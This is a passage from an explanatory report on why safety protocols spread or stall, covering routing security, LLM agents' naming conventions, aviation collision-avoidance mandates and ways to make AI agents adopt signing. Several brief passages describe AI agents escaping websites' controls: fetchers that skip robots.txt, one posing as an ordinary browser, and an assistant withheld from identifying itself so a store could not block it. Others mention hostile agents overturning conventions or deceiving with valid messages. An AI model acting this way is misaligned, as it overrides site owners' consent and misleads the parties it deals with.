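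Some providers had a reason to turn the protocol off. An Indian provider could increase its income by doing so, because some traffic would then reach it through a paying customer. Gill and colleagues expect that providers would rarely gain by turning the protocol off across their whole network, but they found that at least 10 per cent could gain by turning it off for at least one destination. Providers can gain this way if they earn money from traffic that arrives from customers. The team proved that providers never gain by turning the protocol off if they earn money from traffic they deliver to customers.

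Network engineers disputed the economics. Bush (2011), in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, argued that carrying more traffic can cost providers more than it earns, and that they have usually tried to shed traffic when it does. Bush expected security to drive adoption, and thought the main obstacle was operators' reluctance to give the registries that issue certificates power over their routing. The simulation also assumes that providers prefer to send traffic through paying customers, but Bush said some of the largest do not. Patrick Gilmore replied that the large networks he had checked did, although he had checked only a few customers.

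Goldberg (2011) replied that the paper is about how best to spread path validation, on the premise that as many networks as possible should have it. According to the paper, the model cannot predict what will happen in practice. Operators have hardly deployed path validation since, so the cascade remains untested.

More adoption would not necessarily have brought much more safety. The simulation included no attacks, and under the plan, networks would consider security only after cost and path length. Schapira and Goldberg, who co-wrote the plan, later found with Lychev in the study described in the previous section that this ranking gives adopters the least protection. In a marketplace, a rule that favours signed sellers only when prices are equal would likewise encourage signing without stopping a fraudster who offers a lower price.

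### Conventions among language models

Agents may also settle on a shared practice without anyone promoting it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language-model agents play a simple naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered only their last few turns and did not know they belonged to a larger group.

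When groups of 24 agents chose among ten names, every group settled on a single name, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. Some names won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when they had no memory of earlier turns. Testing one agent alone would therefore not have revealed which convention the group would adopt.

The researchers then tested how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention. They started with a group that had agreed on one of two names and added agents that always used the other. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent. In one case, the agents abandoned the established name without any committed agents. The result depended on the model and on which name was already in use. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which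 the critical mass was about 25 per cent.

The points alone do not explain this range. An agent that knew how common each name was would score higher by switching only when more than half the others used the new one. The much lower figures suggest that the models' own tendencies, and chance runs of encounters with committed agents, can matter more than the points. This makes it hard to estimate an agent protocol's critical mass from its costs and benefits, and it means a small group of hostile agents might be able to overturn a useful convention.

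A safety protocol differs from these names because an agent gives something up to use it. If an agent lost 60 points each time it used the new name, it would need to expect 70 per cent of the others to use that name before switching, instead of 50 per cent. Ashery and colleagues did not test such a penalty, and all the agents in each group ran on the same model. Agents in their game also could not free ride, because they gained points only by using the same name as their partner. With a one-sided protocol, an agent can benefit from its partner's precautions while taking none itself.

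## What aviation's transponder mandates show

American aircraft owners have faced these choices for more than fifty years, and their record is a rough test of the theory. A transponder mainly helps others detect the aircraft that carries it, while TCAS and ADS-B In depend on what other aircraft transmit. If the theory is right, too few owners will buy a transmitter voluntarily, and receivers will be of little use until most aircraft transmit.

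### Two collisions and two rules

Civil transponders descend from a wartime radar system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Airlines had good reason to install them because controllers could then track their aircraft more reliably. A private owner who flew in clear weather and rarely spoke to a controller gained much less. By the mid-1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required altitude-reporting transponders in the busiest terminal areas and at higher altitudes. Elsewhere, owners could mostly choose whether to install one.

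On 25 September 1978, a Boeing 727 descending into San Diego struck a small Cessna, and 144 people died. A controller had told the 727's crew about the Cessna, and they reported seeing it but then lost sight of it. Both aircraft had transponders, and an alarm sounded at the radar facility 19 seconds before the collision. But neither aircraft had equipment that could use the other's transponder signals to warn its own pilots.

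On 31 August 1986, a DC-9 airliner descending towards Los Angeles struck a small Piper over the suburb of Cerritos, and 82 people died. The Piper had strayed into the controlled area around the airport without permission, and its transponder did not report altitude, although the rules for that area required it to. TCAS on the DC-9 could have alerted the crew to look for the Piper, but without the Piper's altitude it could not have told them whether to climb or descend.

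After the midair collisions at San Diego and Cerritos, the United States required both transponders and TCAS. More transponders would not have helped at San Diego, and TCAS alone would have been of limited use at Cerritos. In December 1987, Congress passed a law requiring TCAS on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats, and later extended the deadline to the end of 1993. A 1988 FAA rule required most aircraft within 30 nautical miles of the busiest airports to carry altitude-reporting transponders from July 1989, with exceptions for balloons, gliders and some aircraft built without an electrical system.

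After a collision in Indiana killed 83 people in 1969, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, called for a collision avoidance system in all civil aircraft. According to Homendy (2026), *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, it took another two decades and an act of Congress before the FAA implemented TCAS. Homendy chairs the NTSB and was urging Congress to pass another mandate, but the dates support the complaint about delay.

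### Why small aircraft did not need TCAS

TCAS needs its own interrogator, antennas, computer and cockpit display, so it costs far more than a transponder. It also works well when only one of two aircraft has it, as long as the other has an altitude-reporting transponder. Regulators could therefore require transponders on nearly every aircraft in busy airspace and TCAS only on aircraft carrying many people.

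Suppose 10 per cent of the aircraft near an airport are airliners carrying 150 people each, the rest are light aircraft carrying two, and aircraft encounter each other at random. If every aircraft has a transponder but only the airliners have TCAS, TCAS can act only in the 19 per cent of encounters that involve an airliner, but those encounters account for 90 per cent of the people at risk.

If the light aircraft had no transponders, TCAS could act only when two airliners met, and the figure would fall from 90 to 9 per cent. Most of the protection for airline passengers therefore depends on equipment that private owners have to buy. These owners have little reason to buy a transponder unless it brings them some other benefit, and the 1988 rule supplied one by requiring a transponder for flying near a major airport.

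Putting TCAS on the light aircraft too would cover the remaining 10 per cent, but would take nine times as many units as the airliners need. The real ratio is even higher, at about 20 general aviation aircraft (a category that covers most private and business flying) for every US airliner.

The number of passenger seats was an imperfect way to decide which aircraft needed TCAS, because a large cargo aircraft has hardly any but can still destroy a full airliner in a collision. The FAA later covered large cargo aircraft with a rule based on weight, which took effect in 2005.

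### A deadline for ADS-B Out

ADS-B Out was harder to introduce than TCAS because many of its benefits required everyone to have it. For example, controllers could safely let aircraft fly closer together only if every aircraft in the area broadcast its position accurately. If 95 per cent of aircraft had ADS-B Out and these were spread at random, the chance that all 50 aircraft in an area had it would be only 8 per cent.

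The FAA set up an advisory committee before it proposed a rule. In the order establishing the committee, *ADS-B Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2007), the agency predicted that some owners would adopt ADS-B voluntarily but that adoption was unlikely to reach all the aircraft that needed it. The committee, whose members came from industry, government and airspace user groups, agreed. It expected a mandate, but asked for financial incentives and operational benefits to reward early adopters. It trusted the FAA to build the ground stations, but doubted whether the agency could approve the new flight procedures that would make early adoption worthwhile.

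In May 2010, the FAA published a rule requiring ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace from 1 January 2020. Owners had almost ten years to comply and little to lose by waiting. In December 2016, with three years left, just over 18 per cent of US general aviation aircraft had the equipment.

The FAA had begun offering $500 rebates to owners of single-engine piston aircraft that September. About half of the 20,000 rebates remained unclaimed after a year, and the FAA reopened the scheme in 2018. Installation typically cost a few thousand dollars, so the rebate covered only a small part of the price. Owners who regularly used controlled airspace would have to buy the equipment by 2020 anyway, so the rebate affected only when they bought it.

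Adoption accelerated as the deadline approached. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2019) counted 73,421 aircraft that complied on 1 June 2019, nearly 69 per cent more than 13 months earlier. That was 46 per cent of the 159,656 aircraft that the FAA expected to be equipped.

| Type of aircraft | Expected to equip | Compliant on 1 June 2019 | Adoption rate by aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
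| Large US airlines | 4,763 | 3,849 | 81% |
| Regional US airlines | 1,777 | 1,290 | 73% |
| Smaller US airlines | 518 | 227 | 44% |
| International operators | 9,276 | 5,561 | 60% |
| General aviation, jet and turboprop | 22,596 | 14,166 | 63% |
| General aviation, piston | 120,726 | 48,328 | 40% |

Most of the aircraft counted have piston engines, so the 46 per cent rate mostly describes small private aircraft. Adoption measured by flying time was probably higher, because airliners spend much more time in the air. Large airlines had also waited, and only a third of their aircraft complied in May 2018, eight years after the rule. The number of their aircraft that complied more than doubled over the next 13 months.

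The airlines met the 2020 deadline, but many private owners did not. NBAA (2020), the business aviation association, reported in June that owners had equipped another 21,175 aircraft since the start of the year. Over half of these installations must have taken place in January and February, since fewer than 10,000 took place from March to May, the first months of the pandemic.

By then, almost 100,000 general aviation aircraft had ADS-B Out, roughly 70 per cent of the number the FAA had expected. The other 30 per cent were not necessarily breaking the rule. Some owners rarely or never fly in the controlled airspace where it applies, and the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General noted that nobody knew how many of them would never equip their aircraft. The share of aircraft with ADS-B Out could therefore be much higher in that airspace than in the whole fleet.

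The rule also allowed some exceptions. An owner without ADS-B Out could ask air traffic control for permission to fly at least an hour in advance, but controllers could refuse. Operators that had the right transponder but needed a better satellite receiver could apply for an extension to the end of 2024. These exceptions made the deadline easier to enforce because the FAA did not have to choose between grounding such aircraft and abandoning the rule.

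In an audit completed in December 2019, the inspector general's staff found that operators were installing ADS-B Out primarily because of the mandate, though they also considered the cost and possible operational benefits. The timing of installations fits this explanation better than a gradual network effect, since adoption surged as the deadline approached rather than after it passed some critical mass.

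The record shows that a mandate with an enforceable deadline worked, but not exactly how many owners would have adopted the equipment without one. The 18 per cent in 2016 includes people who bought early because they knew they would eventually have to, which makes voluntary demand look too high. But some owners who wanted the equipment may have waited for prices to fall before the deadline, which would make it look too low.

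Europe requires ADS-B Out only on aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or can cruise faster than 250 knots, and it exempts those certified before June 1995. According to NBAA, the European Commission also postponed its deadlines because of the pandemic. A European pilot who relies on ADS-B In may therefore miss many of the small aircraft that an American pilot would see near a major airport.

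### Why ADS-B In remained optional

The 2020 deadline for transmitters (ADS-B Out) made receivers (ADS-B In) much more useful. Suppose 30 per cent of aircraft have receivers, and all of those also have transmitters. If 46 per cent of aircraft have transmitters, as in June 2019, at least one aircraft would see the other in 19 per cent of random encounters between two aircraft. If every aircraft had a transmitter, the figure would be 51 per cent. A transmitter mandate turns the receiver into a one-sided protocol, because a pilot who buys one no longer depends on other pilots' choices.

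In 2012 Congress directed the FAA to start work on rules for ADS-B In. The FAA asked an industry group, the ADS-B In Aviation Rulemaking Committee, how to design a mandate whose benefits would exceed its costs before 2035. The committee answered in *Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast In Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2012) that the FAA should not propose a mandate. It had reached the same conclusion in September 2011, and it again preferred financial and operational incentives.

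Some of the committee's reasons were technical. ADS-B Out is a single function, but ADS-B In can mean anything from a simple traffic display to a system that helps an airliner keep a precise distance behind another. The committee had examined ten such uses, each with its own equipment standards, crew training and approvals. Several were still in development, so an airline that bought equipment early might have had to replace it.

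Timing was another objection. The committee estimated that manufacturers would need at least two years after the standards were ready to bring equipment to market, and that major airlines would then need about six years to install it. It also expected most of the economic benefits to come from a few busy airports, so many operators would pay for equipment they rarely used.

The committee's opposition to an immediate mandate is not surprising, since its co-chairs came from trade associations whose members would have had to pay for it. Its case was still reasonable. But it judged ADS-B In largely as a business investment, and the economic benefits of closer spacing were much less certain than the safety benefit of a basic traffic alert. A narrower rule covering only traffic alerts would have avoided some of that uncertainty.

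Some operators and pilots have adopted ADS-B In voluntarily. American Airlines has fitted it to more than 300 Airbus A321s, and many private pilots use a portable receiver with a tablet. Homendy says such a receiver costs a few hundred dollars. But in November 2024 the FAA told the NTSB that existing requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more for the time being.

### The Washington collision

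On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about to land, and the helicopter was on a training flight along a published route beside the Potomac. The helicopter's crew had told the controller they could see the jet and would keep clear. Cockpit recordings suggest they never realised a collision was coming.

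The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, which military aircraft could switch off on sensitive missions. The Army treated this flight's route as sensitive. The crew appear to have tried to turn the system on about eight minutes before the collision, but it did not transmit.

Homendy (2026) concludes in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the helicopter's missing ADS-B broadcast did not cause the collision. The helicopter's transponder was answering interrogations, so the controller could see it on radar and the jet's TCAS could detect it. The jet had no ADS-B In, so its crew could not have received a broadcast even if the helicopter had sent one.

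TCAS warned the jet's crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision, but did not show where it was. The crew were busy with the landing and had been trained not to manoeuvre on such a warning alone. TCAS gave no instruction to climb because it suppresses those instructions close to the ground during a descent to avoid false alarms.

The NTSB simulated the alerts that ADS-B In could have provided. A suitable system would have alerted the jet's crew 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, each time giving the helicopter's direction, height and distance. The helicopter's crew received no warning, but a traffic application on their tablets could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision.

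The jet was already broadcasting, so the helicopter's crew needed only a working receiver and an alert they could hear. ADS-B In only receives transmitted positions, so the estimate for the jet also depends on the helicopter broadcasting or on ground stations relaying its radar position to the jet. An extra 40 seconds would have given both crews a much better chance, although no simulation can show how they would have reacted.

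The tablets also show why having the equipment is a poor measure of adoption. Both helicopter pilots had a tablet that could display traffic, probably strapped to a thigh. They were flying low at night with night-vision goggles and had little chance to look down. The tablets' audio was not connected to their helmets, so they would not have heard an alert over the engine. A survey might have counted the helicopter as having ADS-B In, even though the tablets provided no protection.

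Better equipment would not have removed the collision's other causes. The helicopter route allowed as little as 75 feet of vertical separation from aircraft landing on that runway, and one controller was doing two jobs. In roughly the seven years before March 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of each other 348 times. Those near misses did not lead to a mandate, but the collision made one a priority for Congress.

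### Rival bills and a late deal

The Senate's ROTOR Act, which passed unanimously in December 2025, would have required ADS-B In wherever an aircraft must have ADS-B Out. The House's ALERT Act, introduced in early 2026, was narrower. According to an NTSB comparison of the bills, in some of this airspace the ALERT Act's original text would have required ADS-B In only for turbine-powered civil aircraft, and it exempted many experimental aircraft altogether.

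The ALERT Act's wording was also weaker because it referred to equipment "capable" of receiving broadcasts, which the NTSB distinguished from equipment in use. A committee that included industry would have negotiated the details, and the FAA would have had to adopt its recommendations. In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) told the House committees that it could not support the bill in that form. The House passed its version in April, and the two chambers spent months negotiating.

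On 7 December 2026, their leaders announced a deal. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that aircraft that must have ADS-B Out would also need working ADS-B In by 31 December 2031. The requirement would cover airlines, business jets, private aircraft and the military. According to Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, larger aircraft would need integrated systems with audible and visual alerts, while some others could use portable devices. As in the 1980s, large aircraft would need expensive equipment and small ones would have a cheaper alternative.

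Military aircraft were the last obstacle to a deal. The 2012 committee had recommended exempting them from any ADS-B In requirement. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that negotiators settled the civilian terms a month before the military ones. Under the deal, routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer be exempt from broadcasting, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Aircraft on special missions would still be exempt.

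When its sponsors announced the deal, both chambers still had to vote on the final text, probably as part of a larger package at the end of the year, and the president had to sign it. If it passes and the deadline holds, the requirement will take full effect 23 years after the NTSB's 2008 call for ADS-B In. A receiver for a light aircraft costs a few hundred dollars, so the price explains only a small part of that delay.

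### Why glider pilots did not need a mandate

Glider pilots adopted FLARM, a collision warning device, with much less compulsion. A group of Swiss pilots developed it after a series of collisions between gliders, and it went on sale in 2004. Each device broadcasts the glider's position and predicted path, receives the same information from other devices, and warns the pilot if another glider's path is likely to cross theirs. It spread quickly through gliding clubs in Europe and is now standard equipment in many of them.

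FLARM can reach critical mass within a single gliding club, even though it works only when both gliders carry it. Gliders gather in the same rising air, often close to their home airfield, and circle within sight of each other, so many of their close encounters may be with others from their own club. Suppose 60 per cent of a glider's close encounters are of this kind. If the club fits FLARM to its whole fleet, the device covers at least 60 per cent of each glider's encounters even if nobody else in the country has one.

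FLARM also benefits its buyer directly, because it combines a transmitter that makes the aircraft visible with a receiver that lets the pilot get warnings. Buying ADS-B Out alone mainly helps controllers and other pilots. FLARM also suits gliders better than TCAS does, since it uses little power and accounts for their circling, which would otherwise set off constant false alarms.

Adoption was not entirely voluntary, because some competitions and gliding organisations later made FLARM compulsory. FLARM also does not warn a glider pilot about an approaching light aircraft that has no compatible device, and the owner of that aircraft may meet gliders too rarely to buy one. Clustering helped adoption start, but it gives outsiders no reason to adopt FLARM.

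### How far the comparison carries

The distinction between sending and receiving also applies to AI agents. Signed requests protect a website only if it checks the signatures, just as the jet near Washington could not have used a broadcast without a receiver. Operators will probably also delay an expense that mostly benefits others until they need it for access. But agents differ from aircraft in ways that affect how quickly they adopt a protocol, how easily anyone can measure adoption and how much it improves safety.

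Software can change much faster than aircraft. Major airlines would have needed about six years to install ADS-B In, whereas the operator of a hosted agent can add a protocol for all its users in one update. Aviation's decades of delay are therefore a poor guide to how long agents will take to adopt a protocol, at least where a few large operators control most of the traffic. But an agent's operator can drop a protocol just as quickly if it starts to cost them business, while an aircraft owner who has paid for a transponder has little reason to remove it.

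Agents are also much harder to count than aircraft. The FAA could estimate that 159,656 aircraft would need ADS-B Out because each is a physical object, usually with a registered owner. But one person can create a thousand agents in an afternoon and delete them the next day, so regulators would have no stable population to measure if a rule applied to each agent.

Pilots and AI agents probably differ most in their motives. Pilots almost always want to avoid a collision, so an aircraft with working equipment can usually be trusted to report its position honestly. A purchasing agent, however, may gain from concealing its plans or claiming stock it does not need. Wider adoption nearly always makes flying safer, but among agents it may bring in hostile participants, which can use valid messages to deceive others.

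Non-adopters are also easier to detect in aviation than on the web. Primary radar can detect an aircraft with no transponder, and controllers can often direct others away from it. A website may have no reliable way to tell an unsigned agent from a person, which makes a rule harder to enforce.

The FAA can refuse an aircraft entry to American airspace if it lacks the right equipment, but no authority has that power over the whole web. A marketplace or payment network can set conditions for its own users, much as the FAA does around a busy airport, but agents that don't meet them can trade elsewhere. Agents may also be subject to the laws of several countries at once. Even with a single regulator, the United States left a gap in its rules for military flights in some of its busiest airspace, and lawmakers did not agree to narrow it until almost two years after the Washington collision.

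Aviation regulators have been able to learn from their failures. After the Washington collision, investigators spent a year on the case and published more than 19,000 pages of evidence, including simulations of equipment that neither crew had. When two companies' agents cause a loss, the records may be private, incomplete or spread between firms that blame each other. Without an investigator like aviation's, it could take longer to show that a protocol should be required, even if operators could then install it in a day.

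## When incentives are enough and when a mandate is needed

A company deciding whether to adopt a protocol compares how it would do with and without it. In the earlier example of a two-sided protocol, the first company to adopt lost 8 a month, because the protocol cost 10 and was worth only 2 while nobody else used it. Governments and platforms have six main ways to close this kind of gap.

| Instrument | How it changes the comparison | What would offset a loss of 8 a month |
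|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Adopting costs less | A payment of 8 |
| Better service | Adopters earn more | Extra profit of 8 |
| Access condition | Non-adopters lose business | Lost profit of 8 |
| Priority | Non-adopters yield more often | Eight more concessions that cost 1 each |
| Liability | Non-adopters pay for harm | A 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, if victims recover 80% of it |
| Legal duty | Non-adopters risk a fine | A 4% chance of a fine of 200 |

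Subsidies and better service reward adopters, who will come forward to claim them. The other instruments penalise non-adopters, so they work only if someone can identify the non-adopters.

### A rule with nothing behind it

None of these instruments backs the robots.txt file. A program can fetch the pages that the file disallows, and it doesn't have to read the file at all.

Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI services about pages on two websites that the researchers ran, and recorded every request the sites received (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Anthropic's fetcher, the program that retrieves pages for its model, made 99.9 per cent of its page requests within an hour after requesting robots.txt. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, and the researchers found no request for it that they could attribute to xAI's. xAI's fetcher also identified itself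 as an ordinary browser, so a site could not have written a rule that named it.

The test sites allowed every crawler on every page. The experiment therefore shows that two companies' fetchers did not check the rules, but it did not test whether they would enter pages a site had closed. Because a fetcher that never reads the rules can follow them only by accident, the difference matters little to a publisher.

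OpenAI argues that robots.txt may not apply when a person has asked for the page, because the rule is meant for automatic crawling. Anthropic makes no such exception. Each company can choose its own reading, and the stricter one puts a company at a disadvantage, because its users get answers from fewer pages. An overloaded site can also send a Retry-After header, a voluntary signal to wait before trying again, but Chen and colleagues found that no service acted on it.

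### Subsidies

In 2009 the US Congress offered hospitals money to adopt electronic health records. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared eligible hospitals with ineligible ones. The adoption rate among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. If the annual rise would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the payments added nearly 8 points a year.

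The subsidy came with a penalty, because Medicare, the public insurer, later cut payments to hospitals that failed to adopt. Hospitals bought systems from different vendors, and sharing records between them lagged well behind adoption. A subsidy produces more of whatever its sponsor measures, so if a government paid AI companies for each product that supports signing, it might get many products that can sign but few signed payments.

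The money also has to cover enough of the cost, which the FAA's rebates for ADS-B Out failed to do.

### How websites treat agents that declare themselves

A website can reward adopters by serving them better. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how merchants treat agents that announce themselves. On 30 September 2026, the researchers sent two openly labelled programs, a simple page fetcher and an automated browser, to the home pages of 555 merchant sites. Both programs named their operator, and neither tried to get round a barrier.

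Both programs could read the home page at 391 sites (70 per cent), and neither could at 105 (19 per cent). The share that neither could read was 8 per cent for sports and venue sites, 29 per cent for retailers and 43 per cent for travel sites, although the sample included only 35 travel sites. Sixty-three sites refused even the request for robots.txt, so a program built to follow their rules could not read them.

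The team also examined four large merchants in more detail. Three blocked the declared programs from the pages that list their offers. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could open those pages at all three.

These results don't prove that declaring caused the refusals. The researchers sent no undeclared program for comparison, and the browser assistant differed from the others in more than its label. The declared programs also carried no signature and had not registered with any service that filters bots, so a signed agent from a well-known operator might do better. Repeating the census with such an agent would test this.

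If declared agents fare worse, operators have a reason to stop declaring. Suppose an operator earns $1 for each purchase its agent completes, and the agent attempts 1,000 a month. If 19 per cent of shops refuse agents that declare themselves, and only 5 per cent detect and refuse those that don't, declaring costs the operator $140 a month, plus the cost of any signing keys. The shops could remove this $140 cost by catching many more undeclared agents or, much more easily, by admitting declared ones.

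Refusing declared agents also keeps out benign agents rather than harmful ones. The shop in the earlier example had 500 visits from benign agents and 100 from harmful agents that never sign. If 20 per cent of the benign visits are signed and the shop blocks all signed visits, it loses 100 benign visits and stops no harmful ones. The blocked operators may then stop signing, which would leave the shop knowing less about its visitors than before.

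Perplexity, which makes an AI browser called Comet, had to choose whether to let Amazon identify the browser's assistant. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the dispute by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

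Websites have reason to block agents because an agent can read an article without anyone seeing the ads, and the site often pays when a customer disputes an agent's order. But Rijo reports that Cloudflare expects blocking to become impractical once most traffic comes from agents. A shop that blocked agents would then turn away most of its customers.

### Conditions set by gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a platform, payment network or infrastructure company that can make adoption a condition of access. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk email senders to authenticate their messages. Google applied its full rules to anyone who sent 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders had to publish a list of the servers that may send mail for their domain, sign each message cryptographically, and tell receivers what to do with messages that failed the checks. By Google's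 count, Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion.

A retailer that cannot reach Gmail loses contact with many of its customers, so access was worth far more than the work of meeting Google's condition. The timing also helped. The signing standard dated from 2007 and the large mail services already checked signatures, so senders only had to turn on something known to work. But spammers can authenticate their mail too, and Google also told bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users reported as spam below 0.3 per cent.

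Payment networks come closest to this kind of power over shopping agents. Visa and Mastercard have schemes for recognising agents, and other protocols record what the customer authorised. But de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that these protections work only where a merchant has adopted them. An agent that belongs to no scheme can often still type a card number into an ordinary checkout page, as a person would. The schemes therefore reward recognised agents but do little to penalise the others.

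Companies that filter traffic for websites could also set conditions. One large network now blocks by default the bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements on new domains. A default like this reaches many sites without their owners deciding anything, but it will encourage signing only if signed agents can get an exception.

Defaults can also spread a protocol. Of 429 merchant sites in the census, 28 had published a file for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for checkouts between agents and businesses. Twenty-one of those sites ran on the same hosted shopping platform, so the platform's default may explain most of the adoption.

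### Priority for adopters

A priority rule makes non-adopters give way. In August 2025, the FAA proposed giving drones that fly beyond their operator's sight right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions listed in its *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). A drone would still have to yield to any aircraft that broadcasts its position, is taking off or landing, is in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or is over the most densely populated areas. In all other cases, a pilot who doesn't broadcast would have to yield to the drone.

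The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but rejected the idea because of the cost to owners. It plans instead to define a cheap portable transmitter that pilots could use solely to keep right of way, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). Drones would not be allowed to use ADS-B Out, because so many transmitters could overload its frequencies. A protocol whose users share a limited channel can therefore have too many adopters.

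Pilots objected strongly. The FAA received about 3,100 comments, more than half of which discussed right of way, and many commenters questioned whether crewed aircraft could yield to drones in practice. AOPA, which represents American aircraft owners and pilots, opposes letting drones fly out of sight unless they can detect and avoid nearby crewed aircraft.

The objection points to a weakness in priority rules generally. A pilot cannot yield to a small drone without noticing it, and a pilot without a transmitter may have no receiver either. The rule would give that pilot a reason to buy a transmitter, but until they did, it could make their encounters with drones more dangerous, because the drone would be flown on the assumption that they will move. Priority is safer when someone else enforces it. If a seller serves signed agents first when stock is short, fewer servers are left for unsigned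 agents, and the rule works without unsigned agents having to notice anyone or agree to anything.

The FAA reopened comments on right of way in January 2026. On 3 December, Ryan reported that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and that the FAA had four days left to meet its legal deadline. The right-of-way provision was therefore still a proposal.

### Liability

Liability makes a non-adopter pay for harm that adoption would have prevented. In October 2015, the card networks shifted losses from counterfeit cards from the bank to the shop at most American shops, if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the magnetic stripe. By Visa's count, the number of shops that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.1 million in December 2018, and losses from counterfeit cards fell by 76 per cent at shops that had upgraded.

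A chip protects a card payment only if both the card and the terminal support it. Card networks put fraud losses on whichever side had not adopted chips, so a shop could no longer gain by waiting. However, chips don't protect online purchases, and fraudsters moved there.

With agents, it is often harder to show who held back. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues saw no signed offer before the point of purchase at the four large merchants they examined, so the agent had only its own record of the terms. They then assessed 330 merchants with automatic rules. Using the pages that a simple fetcher could read, the rules could determine the full price, including tax and delivery, at only 18. If an agent exceeds its budget at one of the others, the customer may be unable to prove whether the agent or the merchant was at fault. Signed offers would make liability easier to assign, so liability works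 better as an instrument after some merchants have adopted them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of a bill in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It was not law in early December 2026. Such a clause would give developers a strong reason to add one-sided protections, like a hold on unusually large orders. It would do less for two-sided protocols, because a developer cannot make the other party adopt them. It could also fail to cover the person best placed to prevent the harm, if someone else runs the agent on a downloaded model and removes its limits.

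### Legal duties that fell short

The TRACED Act, which Congress passed in 2019, led to a rule requiring American telephone companies to authenticate callers. The caller's company signs each call and states how confident it is that the caller may use the number, and the receiving company checks the signature. Large companies had to do this on the internet-based parts of their networks by June 2021. Three years later, only about 40 per cent of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus, which sells software to telephone companies.

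Many signatures never arrive because older parts of the network cannot carry them. If calls cross three networks and each preserves 75 per cent of the signatures it receives, only 42 per cent of calls will arrive with one. A duty that exempts one link in a chain can therefore lose much of its effect. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, proposed extending the duty to the older networks.

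Signatures have not kept out dishonest callers either. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Biden. The caller had falsified the number, but Lingo Telecom had signed the calls with the highest level of confidence. It later agreed to pay $1 million. The law had required the company to sign the calls, but the signature's reliability depended on how well the company had checked its customer.

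American regulators proposed a similar duty for cars and then dropped it. In December 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed requiring a short-range radio in every new car so that cars could exchange warnings of likely collisions. The agency estimated that the radios would cost $135 to $301 per car and save about 1,000 lives a year in the long run.

The early benefits would have been small, because a radio is useless unless the other car has one. If owners replaced 7 per cent of cars a year, 35 per cent of cars would have a radio after five years, and both cars would have one in about 12 per cent of encounters. Few buyers would pay for that voluntarily, which was a good argument for a mandate.

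But the industry had not settled on a standard. Many carmakers and telecoms companies came to favour a rival radio based on mobile phone technology. In 2020 the FCC gave more than half of the frequencies reserved for road safety to Wi-Fi and assigned the rest to the rival. The road safety agency withdrew its proposal in 2023, seven years after making it. If the rule had taken effect in 2017, regulators would have chosen a technology before the industry had. Carmakers might have put an obsolete radio in millions of cars, or the mandate might have settled the contest and kept the original radio in use.

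### The law on AI agents in late 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from the Amazon store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted this preliminary injunction on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to such AI agents.

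The decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read this to mean a person or an organisation. They treated the assistant as the customer's tool, so they concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminally liable for using an agent.

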